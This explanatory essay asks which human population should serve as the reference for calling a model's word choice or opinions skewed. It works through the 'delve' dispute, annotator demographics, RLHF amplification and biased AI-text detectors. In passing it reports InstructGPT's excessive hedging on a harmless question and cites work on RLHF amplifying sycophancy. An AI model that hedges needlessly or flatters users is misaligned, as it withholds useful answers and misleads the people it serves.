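# Which human population should be the reference when a model's behavior is called skewed

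## What it means to call a model skewed, and compared with whom

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. People who use chatbots built on such models notice habits, such as a favorite word or a political lean. Calling a habit a skew involves a comparison, because a word can be too frequent only relative to some other rate, and an opinion can lean only relative to some other spread of opinions. The comparison is usually with a group of people, called the reference population, which the person complaining usually does not name.

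Bommasani and Liang (2022), in *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement*, argued that every measure of bias needs a stated reference. Their example is a translation model that exactly reproduces the patterns in its training data, which has no bias relative to that data but may have plenty relative to some society if the data were already lopsided. They define social bias as the divergence of observed associations from reference associations, which the researcher has to supply. To measure gender bias around the word "scientist", for instance, a researcher counts the passages about scientists that contain words for women and those that contain words for men, turns the two counts into shares, and computes their distance from a reference pair of shares. The same counts give different amounts of bias depending on whether the reference is an even split or the actual makeup of the scientific workforce.

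Bommasani and Liang criticize all earlier work for neglecting the choice of reference. Their own proof suggests this is slightly too harsh, since it shows that several older measures are special cases of theirs with an even split as the reference. Those measures had a reference built into the formula, so nobody had to defend it.

An even split is an ideal and doesn't describe any group of people. It is a recognizable ideal for gender and occupations, but word choice has no equivalent, because nobody thinks all adjectives should be equally common. Complaints about a model's prose therefore tend to compare it with how some people write.

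### Two measures and a worked example

The simplest measure of skew for a single word is the word's rate in the model's text divided by its rate in a reference corpus, a body of texts or recordings that represents a population's usage. A ratio of 1 means no skew, a ratio above 1 means the model overuses the word, and a ratio below 1 means the model underuses it.

Suppose a model uses a certain word 30 times per million words. American journalists use it 10 times per million, the model's users worldwide use it 29 times, and the model's annotators, whom the developer paid to write, rate or compare outputs for training, use it 40 times. These numbers are invented.

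| Reference population | Rate per million words (invented) | Ratio for the model | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| American journalists | 10 | 3.00 | overuse |
| Annotators | 40 | 0.75 | underuse |
| Users worldwide | 29 | 1.03 | normal |

The model is the same in every row. If a developer accepted the journalists' complaint and trained the rate down to 10, the ratio against journalists would be 1, but the ratio against annotators would drop to 0.25 and the ratio against users to 0.34. The change would worsen the existing underuse relative to annotators and create an underuse relative to users.

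Whether a difference is clear also depends on sample size. If each rate came from a sample of one million words, chance alone would often produce a gap about as large as the one between 30 and 40, and only the journalists would clearly differ from the model. With ten million words per group, the annotators would clearly differ too, but the users still would not. Real samples need to be larger than this because a text that uses an unusual word once is likely to use it again. An average can also hide differences within a group. If half of the users write the word 10 times per million and the other half 48 times, their mean is 29, so the model matches the users' average even though no user writes the word at that rate.

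Survey questions call for a different measure, since the thing to compare is a whole distribution of answers. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions:

$$TV(p, q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. It runs from 0 when they are identical to 1 when they don't overlap. Suppose a model, asked the same question many times, agrees in 60% of its answers, stays neutral in 20% and disagrees in 20%, while a national sample splits 40, 20 and 40 (invented numbers). The differences are 0.2, 0 and 0.2, so the distance is 0.2, which is also the share of the model's answers that would have to change to match the sample. Bommasani and Liang use the same sum without the half as their default. The measure doesn't show the direction of a difference, and it treats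 a move from "strongly agree" to "agree" as no smaller than a move to "strongly disagree".

### Every reference is some variety of the language

*The Sociolinguistic Foundations of Language Modeling* (2024), by Grieve, Bartl and colleagues, gives a reason to doubt that there is a plain, neutral English from which all these groups could count as deviating. Its central concept is the variety, a population of texts defined by who produced them, in what situation, and when. Grieve and colleagues, who are linguists at the University of Birmingham, call these three sources of variation dialect, register and period. The whole English language is a variety, and so are twentieth-century Scottish novels by women. A corpus is a sample of texts from a variety. They therefore argue that every language model models some variety, namely the one its training corpus represents, even if the developers never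 worked out which one that was.

Part of this claim is true by definition, because Grieve and colleagues take any sample of texts to represent the smallest variety that contains it. For a huge web crawl, that variety may be too large and shapeless to be a useful description. The claim is useful because it raises the question of whether the corpus represents the variety that the developers meant to model. Grieve and colleagues give the example of a corpus intended to represent American English but drawn mainly from highly educated, middle-class white Americans in the big coastal cities. A model trained on it would fit that group well and serve other Americans worse.

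In the invented comparison above, American journalists differ from the model's users in dialect, but news reports also differ from chatbot answers in register. A word that is common in explanations and rare in reports of events could produce the whole threefold gap, even if journalists used it as often as everyone else when explaining something. A fair test of dialect would hold register and period fixed. In practice, researchers often use whatever corpus is at hand, so the ratio mixes the effects of dialect, register and period.

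A skew, in this sense, is only a measured difference, which may or may not be a fault. Grieve and colleagues think that balanced corpora would bring models closer to the general values of a society, but they concede that this would not align a model with the society's moral aspirations. Some English texts express racist views, so a model trained on a perfectly balanced sample of English would sometimes produce racist text, which would be a fault even though the model matched its reference. Conversely, a model that spells better than its users, or repeats fewer of their false beliefs, is skewed relative to them, but few people would want that skew removed. Grieve and colleagues also suggest deliberately giving some varieties more weight in training, which would move the model away from the reference. Someone would have to choose those weights on grounds beyond a description of how people write.

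### How a model acquires its habits

A model's habits come from at least two stages of training. In the first, developers train it to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection, much of it from the web. The resulting base model has roughly the habits of that collection, because whatever is common in a given kind of text becomes probable when the model writes that kind of text. In the second stage, post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes an influential version of this, which OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Annotators, whom OpenAI called labelers, first wrote example answers for the base model to imitate. They then ranked between four and nine outputs for each prompt, and the researchers trained a second model, the reward model, to predict those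 rankings. Finally, the researchers used reinforcement learning to make the assistant favor outputs that the reward model scored highly. This last step can turn a mild preference among annotators into a strong habit, because training keeps moving toward whatever scores a little better.

Annotators' written answers teach a model their usage, meaning how they write themselves, while their rankings teach it their preferences among the outputs they are shown. The two can differ a good deal, because many people prefer prose they would never write, and rankers can choose only from the outputs available. If a model uses a word more often than its annotators do in their own writing, they may still be responsible, since they may have kept choosing answers that contained it. They may not have favored the word itself, however, because those answers may also have had something else they liked, such as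 a clear structure.

The instructions given to labelers can also skew a model's behavior. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict it accurately. The researchers suspected that this excessive hedging came partly from their own guidance, which told labelers to reward epistemic humility. If so, studying how Filipino or American contractors talk would not have revealed that source. The guidance also asked labelers which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant, so even their preferences were specific to that register.

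### Annotators

The InstructGPT labelers are still among the best-documented annotators of any well-known model. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Of the 19 who answered a voluntary survey, 22% (about four people) were Filipino, 22% were Bangladeshi and 17% were American, and nearly nine in ten had a university degree. The group was not a representative sample of any country, because OpenAI had screened candidates partly on how well their judgments agreed with those of its researchers. Even after this screening, the labelers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. OpenAI's labelers for a summarization project two years earlier, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), were "more likely to be White and American", so the annotator population can change a lot between projects even within one company.

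Most developers disclose much less today. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, some of which cover human-made training data and the instructions given to data workers. The average score was about 40, down from 58 the year before, and training data was among the topics companies disclosed least about. New indicators and newly added companies may explain part of the fall, but most companies scored in both years also dropped. In the crowd worker section of its *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026), Anthropic states that crowd workers help with preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing, but not how many there are or where they live.

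Some of today's annotators are specialists. Business Insider reported that about 1,000 software engineers were giving feedback on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, through the data company Snorkel AI. Occupation defines this population. Its members' judgments about code are presumably worth more than an average person's, but it is less clear why their taste in prose should be.

In other cases, known as AI feedback, a model replaces the human annotator and compares the outputs, often against written principles. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* lists both human annotation and synthetic data, which models generate, among Anthropic's sources. Anthropic says it trained the two Claude models partly on synthetic data from other models and aimed post-training at the values in a document it calls Claude's constitution. A habit acquired this way might come from the people who wrote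 the document, from the annotators of an earlier model, or from nobody in particular.

### Speakers and writers of English

Native speakers are the traditional standard for a language, but most English speakers are not native speakers. Ethnologue, a catalogue of the world's languages, listed about 372 million native English speakers and 1,121 million second-language speakers in 2026, which makes native speakers a quarter of the total. The PIE News, an outlet that covers international education, gives a higher total of roughly 2.3 billion, which would make the native share about a sixth. The estimates differ largely because there is no agreed level of skill at which someone counts as a speaker.

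The distinction between native and non-native speakers also fits some countries badly. India has an estimated 270 million English speakers, nearly as many as the United States, and almost all of them learned English as an additional language. Many use it daily at work or in school, and Indian English has its own settled conventions. If native speakers are the reference, those conventions count as deviations by definition. Using all speakers instead would include many people who are still learning, some of whom use English differently from how they would like to.

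Professional writers are a much smaller group, and their number depends on whether the count includes only novelists and journalists or everyone who writes for a living. They matter more than their number suggests because edited books and newspapers are among the easiest texts to collect into a corpus. The case for using them as the reference rests more on the quality of their writing than on how typical it is. These two standards can conflict, since an editor may well object to a phrase because everybody uses it.

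For opinions and values, the usual candidate for the reference population is a whole country, partly because survey organizations already sample it and partly to correct psychology's reliance on Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies.

### The people who use chatbots

The last candidate is the model's own users, a large and quickly changing population. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that more than a billion people use ChatGPT. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that over half of active users write mainly in a language other than English, most often Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic, and that relative growth since July 2023 has been fastest in Africa and Asia. A reference population based on 2023 users would no longer match current users.

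Figures by country are less complete. TechRepublic's *India Hits 100M Weekly ChatGPT Users, Becoming OpenAI’s Second-Largest Market* reports a count from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, of 100 million weekly users in India, second only to the United States. That was one in eight of the about 800 million weekly users worldwide at the time. For Claude, Anthropic put the American share of use at 21.6% in 2025 data, with India again second. In a later brief, Anthropic put India's share at 5.8% for November 2025.

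OpenAI's figure for India is a count of people and Anthropic's is a share of use, so part of the gap between them could come from how much each person uses the product. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), updated in October, ranks countries by a third measure, messages per person. A small country can rank near the top while having few of the world's users.

Anyone who wants "users worldwide" as the reference has to choose whether to count people or conversations. Counting each person once gives more weight to populous countries, while counting conversations gives more weight to heavy users and the places where they live. Anthropic (2026) found that income per head explains much of the uneven adoption of Claude between countries. For word rates, the reference group also depends on language. A Brazilian who writes to ChatGPT only in Portuguese belongs in a comparison of values but contributes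 nothing to the rate of an English word, so the figure of 29 per million in the invented example, if it described ChatGPT, would come mostly from a minority of its users.

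## The word "delve" among annotators, Nigerian writers and American readers

In early April 2024, the investor and essayist Paul Graham wrote on X that a stranger had emailed him to propose a project, and that the email contained the word "delve". He took this as a sign that ChatGPT had written the email, and added that he disliked the word regardless. According to TheCable (2024), a Nigerian news outlet, he also argued that such words don't belong in spoken English and that people only write them to sound clever. The post got over 17 million views and many angry replies from Nigerians.

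Several of them replied that "delve" is an ordinary word in Nigeria and that they had learned words like it at school. One user pointed out that people who grow up where few others speak English learn it from text, and so use many "written-first" words. Elnathan John called the post "dangerous and colonial", recalling that schools had flogged children for speaking their own languages. Others worried that professors abroad might now treat African students' good vocabulary as evidence of cheating. The two sides were using references that differed in register as well as dialect. Graham compared an email with how people talk, presumably people he knows, while his critics compared it with formal writing in Nigeria.

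A week later, Alex Hern proposed an explanation in the Guardian. AI companies hire many annotators in African countries where English is widespread and wages are low. Hern wrote that "delve" is much more common in Nigerian business English than in England or the United States, and that annotators passed it on through the examples they gave, producing a system that "writes slightly like an African". The programmer Simon Willison, in *How cheap, outsourced labour in Africa is shaping AI English*, called this "a pretty solid theory", and the theory spread widely.

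Hern is right only if Nigerians use "delve" more than other people do and did a good share of the annotation for ChatGPT. There is little public evidence about their share. In OpenAI's small survey of its InstructGPT labelers, the largest groups were Filipino and Bangladeshi. Even if both conditions hold, something else might have caused the overuse.

### How much ChatGPT overused the word

Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, measured the overuse in scientific writing. They compared biomedical abstracts on PubMed from 2020 and 2024 to find words whose use had jumped. They excluded words with an obvious reason to spread, such as "omicron", and listed 50 others. They then had GPT-3.5, an early model behind ChatGPT, summarize 10,000 abstracts from 2020 and write new abstracts from the summaries. Twenty-one of the 50 words were significantly more common in GPT-3.5's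 abstracts than in the originals, including "intricate", "realm", "underscore" and four forms of "delve". "Delves" had the steepest rise of all on PubMed, from 0.21 per million words in 2020 to 14.38 in 2024.

Adding up the four forms in Juzek and Ward's counts gives 218 per million words in the GPT-3.5 abstracts. The size of the skew then depends on the human texts that serve as the reference corpus:

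| Human texts | Forms of "delve" per million words | Ratio for GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Biomedical abstracts | 1.7 | 127 |
| Wikipedia | 2.7 | 80 |
| Mostly news | 4.4 | 50 |
| Preprint abstracts, largely physics, mathematics and computing | 8.3 | 26 |

The first and last rows both describe scientific abstracts, yet the skew differs almost fivefold between them. But the model's rate looks abnormal compared with every row, which is why Juzek and Ward doubt that the model simply copied the word's frequency from its training text.

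They also checked Hern's claim about dialect against the International Corpus of English, a set of comparable collections from many countries, and found no variety in which the 21 words were especially common. This is weak evidence against Hern, because most of the collections contain about a million words. At the rates in the table, each would contain only a handful of uses of "delve", too few to reveal a threefold difference between countries.

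To find which stage of training was responsible, Juzek and Ward needed a model in both its base and post-trained versions. OpenAI has not released ChatGPT's base model, so they used Meta's Llama 2. They measured how well each version predicted the human abstracts and ChatGPT's, with lower scores meaning better predictions. The base model scored nearly the same on both, 1.616 on human text and 1.633 on ChatGPT's. The post-trained model scored 1.051 on human text and 0.886 on ChatGPT's, so post-training had moved Llama toward ChatGPT's way of writing. That suggests the habit comes from post-training, although ChatGPT's abstracts differ from human ones in many ways besides these 21 words.

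### What raters chose

If annotators had rewarded the words, similar people should prefer texts that contain them. Juzek and Ward tested this with 201 participants from India, who read pairs of short abstracts on the same study. ChatGPT wrote both abstracts in each pair, one with at least three of the 21 words and the other with none. In the 607 ratings left after exclusions, participants slightly favored the abstracts without the words, but the difference was small enough to be chance.

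The result changed when Juzek and Ward separated the pairs in which "delve" appeared in the first sentence. In those pairs, participants chose the version without the words about 58% of the time. In the remaining pairs, they very slightly favored the version with the words, again within chance. Juzek and Ward suspect that some participants had learned to associate "delve" with AI. If so, those participants did not represent GPT-3.5's annotators well, because the annotators worked before ChatGPT had made the word notorious. Juzek and Ward also acknowledge that ChatGPT had to force words into the materials, so an abstract might say that something "surpasses" something else when the study had made no comparison.

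In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), Juzek and Ward gave the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.2 the first halves of 9,853 biomedical abstracts from 2020 and had each version write a continuation. The post-trained model used "underscore" 125 times per million words, compared with 4 for the base model, and "nuanced" 51 times, compared with 0.6. It used 814 words significantly more than the base model did, and 813 of these were also more common in its continuations than in the human-written second halves. Whether the reference was the base model or the human text therefore made almost no difference to which words counted as overused.

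For the new test of preferences, the researchers used a post-trained Llama model to write 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts, without asking for any particular words. They discarded versions that were too long or too short, along with any that contained one of the 21 words from the first study. For 30 of the abstracts, they then paired the version that made the most use of words boosted by post-training with the version that made the least. The filter removed "delve", the word that started the dispute, so the experiment did not directly test preferences for it.

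Juzek and Ward recruited 400 people with an average age of 30, 90% of them from Africa and 10% from Southeast Asia, to resemble the workforce that AI companies often hire. They excluded 187 of them, most for failing attention checks. The remaining participants preferred the richer version in 52.4% of their 4,039 ratings.

This preference may well be real, but Juzek and Ward's experiment doesn't establish it. They call it highly significant based on a test that treats all 4,039 ratings as independent, although each person supplied up to 20 ratings and each pair of abstracts received about 135. They also fitted a model that allows for differences between people and between pairs, and they report it as confirmation because its estimate, 0.524, is far from zero. But the estimate should be compared with 0.5, the value for a coin flip. Their figures imply a standard error of about 0.016, so the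 estimate is only 1.5 standard errors above 0.5. If raters had no preference, a gap this large would occur about one time in eight.

The word "nuanced" is also a problem for the explanation. Post-training had increased its use more than that of any other word, by a factor of more than 80, but participants chose the richer version only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", against 54.5% in the other pairs. They may plausibly have recognized "nuanced" as an AI word, as the Indian participants perhaps did with "delve", but the experiment still found no preference for the most overused word on the list.

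The largest gap in the design is that nobody from the Global North took part. If Americans had rated the same pairs and also chosen the richer version 52.4% of the time, the preference could not be attributed to African or Asian English. Hern's hypothesis would be much more plausible if Americans had chosen it only 45% of the time. Juzek and Ward didn't set out to separate these cases, and they say the question needs further research.

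### How a small preference could grow

A preference of 52.4% is too weak for anyone to notice in a single comparison, but training can enlarge it. Suppose that annotators see two versions of an answer, one with a certain word and one without, and prefer the version with the word with probability $p$. The reward model then scores that version higher by $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. Reinforcement learning weighs the score against a penalty, of strength $\beta$, for moving away from the starting model, and the best achievable trade-off is

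$$\frac{\pi(\text{with})}{\pi(\text{without})} = \frac{\pi_0(\text{with})}{\pi_0(\text{without})}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

where $\pi_0$ gives the starting model's probabilities and $\pi$ the trained model's. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) derives this result and applies it to word choice, where the trained model can end up picking the more popular of two words nearly every time. Direct preference optimization, a method that skips the separate reward model, has the same optimum.

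With $p = 0.524$, the odds are 1.10 to 1. At $\beta = 0.1$, training raises them to the tenth power, which gives 2.6 to 1, so a model that started out indifferent would use the word in 72% of cases. At $\beta = 0.02$, the odds for the same model would be about 120 to 1.

Juzek and Ward's mechanism is therefore possible, but it would have to amplify a rare word a lot to make it common. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that the change in a behavior also depends on how much the starting model already varies in it, and the effect nearly disappears when the starting model almost never shows the behavior. If the base model writes "delve" a few times per million words, a factor of 2.6 leaves it rare. Reaching GPT-3.5's 127-fold excess over biomedical authors would take a $\beta$ of about 0.02, or a much stronger preference than 52.4%. The 52.4% preference was also for whole abstracts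 that differed in many words, so the preference for any single word was probably smaller.

### A natural experiment with two Llama models

Chooi (2026), in *Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models*, looked for the annotators' influence in the models themselves. Scale AI ran much of its annotation through Remotasks, a platform that cut off workers in Nigeria, Kenya and Pakistan in March 2024. Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023 and Llama 3.1 in July 2024. If Nigerians helped train the first model and not the second, Llama 2 should have moved closer to Nigerian English during post-training, and Llama 3.1 should not have. Chooi skipped Llama 3 because it came out six weeks after the cutoff.

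The comparison had four steps:

1. Chooi had the base and post-trained versions of both models answer the same two sets of test prompts.
2. He counted every pair of adjacent words in the answers, such as "it is", which gives each model a distribution over word pairs.
3. He did the same for 400,000 words of written Nigerian English and for a sample of written American English with about seven million word pairs.
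4. He measured how far each model's distribution lay from each of the two human ones, and whether post-training had changed the difference.

The measure was the Jensen-Shannon distance. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ with average $M = \frac{1}{2}(P+Q)$, it is

$$JSD(P,Q) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i P_i \log_2\frac{P_i}{M_i} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i Q_i \log_2\frac{Q_i}{M_i}}$$

Like total variation distance, it runs from 0 to 1.

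| Model | Distance to Nigerian English | Distance to American English | American minus Nigerian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, base | 0.6913 | 0.7062 | 0.0149 |
| Llama 2, post-trained | 0.6946 | 0.7128 | 0.0182 |
| Llama 3.1, base | 0.6915 | 0.7064 | 0.0149 |
| Llama 3.1, post-trained | 0.7091 | 0.7224 | 0.0133 |

Chooi's argument depends on the last column, where both base models start at 0.0149. Post-training raised the figure by 0.0033 for Llama 2 and lowered it by 0.0016 for Llama 3.1, as the hypothesis predicts. Post-training moved both models farther from both human corpora, but it moved Llama 2 less far from the Nigerian texts than from the American ones. Chooi's description of Llama 2 as moving toward Nigerian English is therefore true only in a relative sense.

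Both base models in the table are closer to Nigerian than to American English, although the web text they learned from is mostly American. This is probably because the two human corpora differ in size and in the kinds of text they contain, as well as in country. Chooi calls the difference in content a key limitation and says he could find no pair of corpora matched in subject matter. His method cancels any constant offset between the corpora, but not a change in the model's register. If Meta's post-training made Llama 2 more formal, the model would move toward whichever corpus has more formal prose, wherever its annotators lived.

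The word pairs fit that reading fairly well. Those that link post-trained Llama 2 with the Nigerian corpus include "of the", "such as", "it is" and "is not", while those that link Llama 3.1 with the American corpus include "do you", "i was", "it's a" and "it's not". Chooi emphasizes the contractions. He argues that Nigerian annotators would favor "it is" because Nigerians learn English mainly at school and treat formal English as a mark of education. He considers the objection that post-training makes models formal in general, and replies that Llama 3.1 should then have dropped contractions too. But Meta could have decided that its newer model should sound more relaxed. The two lists also seem to differ in genre, with "i was" and "do you" typical of stories or conversation and "such as" typical of exposition.

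It is also uncertain whether the natural experiment happened. Chooi considers it highly likely that Meta used Scale AI, and notes that Meta later bought 49% of the company, but he has no record of Nigerians rating Llama 2's answers. Scale AI's *Scale and Remotasks* (2023) confirms only that contractors around the world supported its work on human feedback. Jon Gold, who reported on the cutoff, gives sensor data from cars as an example of what Remotasks workers labeled, and such work would not affect a model's English. Meta could also have trained Llama 3.1 on ratings collected before March 2024. The two models also differ in size (13 billion parameters against 8 billion), and Meta changed other parts of its post-training between them.

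Chooi counted "delve" separately, and the numbers are tiny:

| Text | Word pairs with "delve" | All word pairs | Rate per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigerian English | 5 | 400,782 | 12.5 |
| American English | 22 | 7,004,385 | 3.1 |
| Llama 2, base | 1 | 256,597 | 3.9 |
| Llama 2, post-trained | 7 | 223,695 | 31.3 |
| Llama 3.1, base | 2 | 243,634 | 8.2 |
| Llama 3.1, post-trained | 12 | 243,718 | 49.2 |

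The Nigerian rate is four times the American one, as Hern would expect. But the Nigerian rate is based on only five pairs, and a standard calculation gives a range of about 1.2 to 11 for the true ratio. This range may be too narrow, because one use of a word can contribute two pairs, one with the word before it and one with the word after.

Post-training multiplied the rate of "delve" by eight in Llama 2 and by six in Llama 3.1. The larger increase in Llama 2 is weak evidence of a Nigerian contribution, because one more pair in the Llama 2 base text would have cut it to fourfold. If Nigerian annotators were the main source of the word, their departure should have reduced its use, but post-trained Llama 3.1 used it about one and a half times as often as post-trained Llama 2. The difference between the counts, 7 and 12, is well within chance, so this doesn't refute Hern either. Chooi concludes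 that the counts are too small to settle the matter.

### Where Nigeria ranks

In *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes*, Ugwuanyi (2026) checked Hern's claim against a much larger collection, the News on the Web corpus, which samples online newspapers and magazines from many English-speaking countries. "Delve into" appeared between 1.47 and 1.69 times per million words from 2018 to 2022, then jumped to 4.68 in 2023 and 4.38 in 2024. Malaysia, Hong Kong and India are among the countries with the highest rates, and Nigeria and Ghana are not near the top. Ugwuanyi, a Nigerian linguist, concludes that the corpus evidence does not support Hern's claim.

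This ranking and Chooi's fourfold ratio can both be correct. Chooi compared Nigeria only with the United States, and Nigerians could use "delve" four times as often as Americans but still less often than Malaysians and Indians. Chooi's Nigerian texts are also a mixture of written genres from before ChatGPT, while Ugwuanyi looked at one phrase in journalism, including years when reporters could use ChatGPT. If newsrooms in some countries adopted ChatGPT faster than others, the ranking could partly reflect that.

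Ugwuanyi's conclusion is therefore a little too strong. Hern compared Nigeria with England and the United States, and a ranking of the leading countries doesn't contradict that comparison. The ranking does undermine the idea that "delve" points to Africa in particular. If annotators' dialects do matter, Asian annotators are at least as plausible a source, although neither the Philippines nor Bangladesh is among the leading countries Ugwuanyi names.

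Ugwuanyi also asks why critics singled out "delve", since it came only ninth in one list of ChatGPT's most common words and thirty-sixth in another. He attributes the choice to an ideology that treats American and British English as the standard from which other varieties deviate. That ideology is easy to find in the dispute, but the word's sudden rise is a simpler explanation. "Delves" grew faster in use than any other word in Juzek and Ward's list, and people notice when a rare word suddenly becomes frequent, even if other words are more common.

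### Dialect, age and hurried rating

Under the dialect explanation, annotators could pass on "delve" through the answers they write or the answers they prefer. Written answers alone can't explain how often models use the word. A model that perfectly imitated Chooi's Nigerian texts would produce about 12 pairs per million, well below both post-trained Llamas and far below GPT-3.5's 218 uses per million in abstracts. Annotators' preferences would therefore have to amplify the word, but the only experiment that tested "delve" itself found that raters avoided it.

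Evidence from other languages also counts against a purely dialectal origin. In *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026), Juzek compared GPT-4.1's continuations of news texts with human ones. A verb meaning roughly "emphasize" was among the overused words in 24 of the 34 languages, according to a summary in *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026). Nigerian English could not directly make such a verb common in so many other languages, but it could do so indirectly, since a model trained mostly on English feedback might also overuse translations of the words it overuses in English. The pattern is equally consistent with a general preference for careful, formal prose that is not specific to any country.

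Age is another possible explanation. Annotators tend to be young, and nearly all the overused words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT. Juzek and Ward suggest that the models may have sped up an ordinary generational change by learning from younger people's preferences. Nobody has tested this by having older and younger raters from the same country judge the same texts.

The third explanation is haste. Raters who must judge long, unfamiliar texts quickly may treat certain words as a sign of quality, because spotting a word takes less time than checking an argument. This seems the most natural explanation for a general preference for learned-sounding words, and it would apply to a hurried rater in Ohio as much as to one in Lagos. Juzek and Ward's experiment was badly suited to detecting this effect, because they paid about $15 an hour, warned participants who answered too fast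 and discarded the quickest ratings, which removed much of the hasty rating.

Annotators may also prefer text that sounds familiar. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that they favor responses to which the base model assigns a high probability, even when the alternatives are equally correct. This preference would help explain stock phrases in general, but it explains "delve" less well because base models rarely use the word.

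An inexpensive experiment could distinguish between most of these explanations. Nigerian, Indian and American raters of various ages would judge the same pairs of texts, half of them under time pressure. The pairs would have to include "delve", and most raters have probably heard by now that the word is associated with AI, so the results might not show what annotators preferred in 2022.

### Normal for whom

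By Chooi's counts, post-trained Llama 3.1 uses "delve" about 16 times as often as American writers and 4 times as often as Nigerian writers. The model overuses the word by either standard, though the skew is smaller when Nigerian writers are the reference. The Nigerians who answered Graham were defending their own use of the word, and their defense is sound even though ChatGPT's rate is abnormally high by Nigerian standards too.

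That defense matters because the label affects people who never used ChatGPT. *Generative AI and linguistic diversity in academic writing and publishing* (Ugwuanyi, Mair and colleagues, 2026) includes a discussion in which Esther Airemionkhale, a Nigerian doctoral researcher in the United States, says she now rewords sentences that contain "delve" or "underscore" so that reviewers won't think AI wrote them. The Nigerian technology site TechCabal instead used the word in the name of its column on AI in Africa, *Delve into AI* (2025).

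If annotators are the reference, whether a model's use of "delve" counts as skewed depends on whether it is compared with the words they use or the words they prefer. Nobody has published a sample of the annotators' own writing that would show how often they use the word. Juzek and Ward conclude that models' word choices match what feedback workers like and may not match what consumers want. If that is right, the training worked as intended, and the complaint is about whose preferences the company collected. However, their evidence that models match the workers' preferences is thin, and they have none for "delve" itself.

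Training Llama 3.1 to use "delve" at the American rate of about 3 per million would satisfy Graham, but the model would use the word only a quarter as often as the Nigerian writers in Chooi's corpus. In Juzek and Ward's tests, the rate fell from 218 per million in GPT-3.5 to about 42 in the newer GPT-4o-mini, which was still well above the rate in every human corpus they checked.

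## AI-text detectors and whose writing counts as human

Paul Graham saw "delve" in an email and concluded that ChatGPT had written it. Universities and scientific conferences now make similar judgments using AI-text detectors, which score how machine-like a piece of writing is. Developers usually decide what human writing looks like by collecting examples of it. The people who wrote those examples become the detector's reference population, and a student who writes differently from them risks being falsely accused of using AI.

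### From a score to a verdict

Many early detectors relied on perplexity, a measure of how predictable a text is to a language model. The model goes through the text from the beginning and, at each point, gives a probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that actually comes next. Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026), in *Different Time, Different Language*, work with the logarithm of perplexity, which they call entropy. If a text has $N$ tokens and the model gave them the probabilities $p_1$ to $p_N$, the entropy is

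$$H = -\frac{\log p_1 + \log p_2 + \dots + \log p_N}{N}$$

and the perplexity is $e^H$. If the model gave every token a probability of one in twenty, the perplexity would be 20 and the entropy about 3. Language models write by picking likely tokens, so their own text tends to score low, and a detector of this kind flags anything below some threshold.

According to Hao (2026), in *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment*, the most common approach is to train a classifier. Developers give it human and machine texts, and training finds features that separate the two, which may or may not include perplexity. The choice of human texts therefore affects both the training and the setting of the threshold.

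A detector has no natural threshold for calling a text machine-written. *Who Writes What* (2025) cites figures from the benchmark *RAID* (2024) in which GLTR, a freely available detector, flagged 99.3% of a set of human texts at a threshold of 0.5, 21% at 0.75 and 0.05% at 0.95. *RAID* concludes that anyone deploying an open classifier must first calibrate it on human text from the domain where it will be used. To calibrate a detector, its operator chooses a tolerable false-positive rate (the share of human texts wrongly flagged), such as 1%, and adjusts the threshold until the detector flags that share of a sample of human texts. That rate holds only for people who write like those in the sample.

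### One threshold and two groups of writers

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a university has 10,000 honest essays, 9,500 by native English speakers and 500 by second-language writers. The native speakers' entropy scores average 3.0 and the second-language writers' average 2.5, with a standard deviation of 0.4 in both groups. Machine-written essays average 1.9, with a standard deviation of 0.3. Scores in each group follow a normal distribution.

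If the developer calibrates on native writers alone, the threshold for a 1% error rate is $3.0 - 2.33 \times 0.4 = 2.07$. Calibrating on second-language writers gives 1.57.

| Writers used to set the threshold | Native essays flagged | Second-language essays flagged | Machine essays caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native | 1% | 14% | 71% |
| Second-language | 0.02% | 1% | 14% |

With the first threshold, the detector wrongly flags 95 native writers and about 70 second-language writers. It is 14 times as likely to flag an honest second-language writer as an honest native one. The pooled rate, 165 of 10,000 or 1.65%, still looks close to the 1% that the developer promised because second-language writers are only 5% of the sample.

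The second threshold protects both groups but misses most of the cheating. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) argues that any detector that sees only a single text faces this kind of trade-off. The hypothesis "a student wrote this" covers many different students, and keeping the error rate low for all of them reduces detection power. The size of the reduction depends on the score, however. In the example, the trade-off would nearly disappear if the detector used a feature that both human groups shared and machines lacked.

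### The TOEFL essays

The best-known evidence of a gap comes from Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*. They ran seven detectors on 88 essays by American eighth-graders and 91 essays from a Chinese educational forum, written for the TOEFL, a test of English as a foreign language. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.22% of the TOEFL essays as AI-generated, compared with 5.19% of the American ones. At least one detector flagged 89 of the 91 TOEFL essays, and all seven flagged the same 18.

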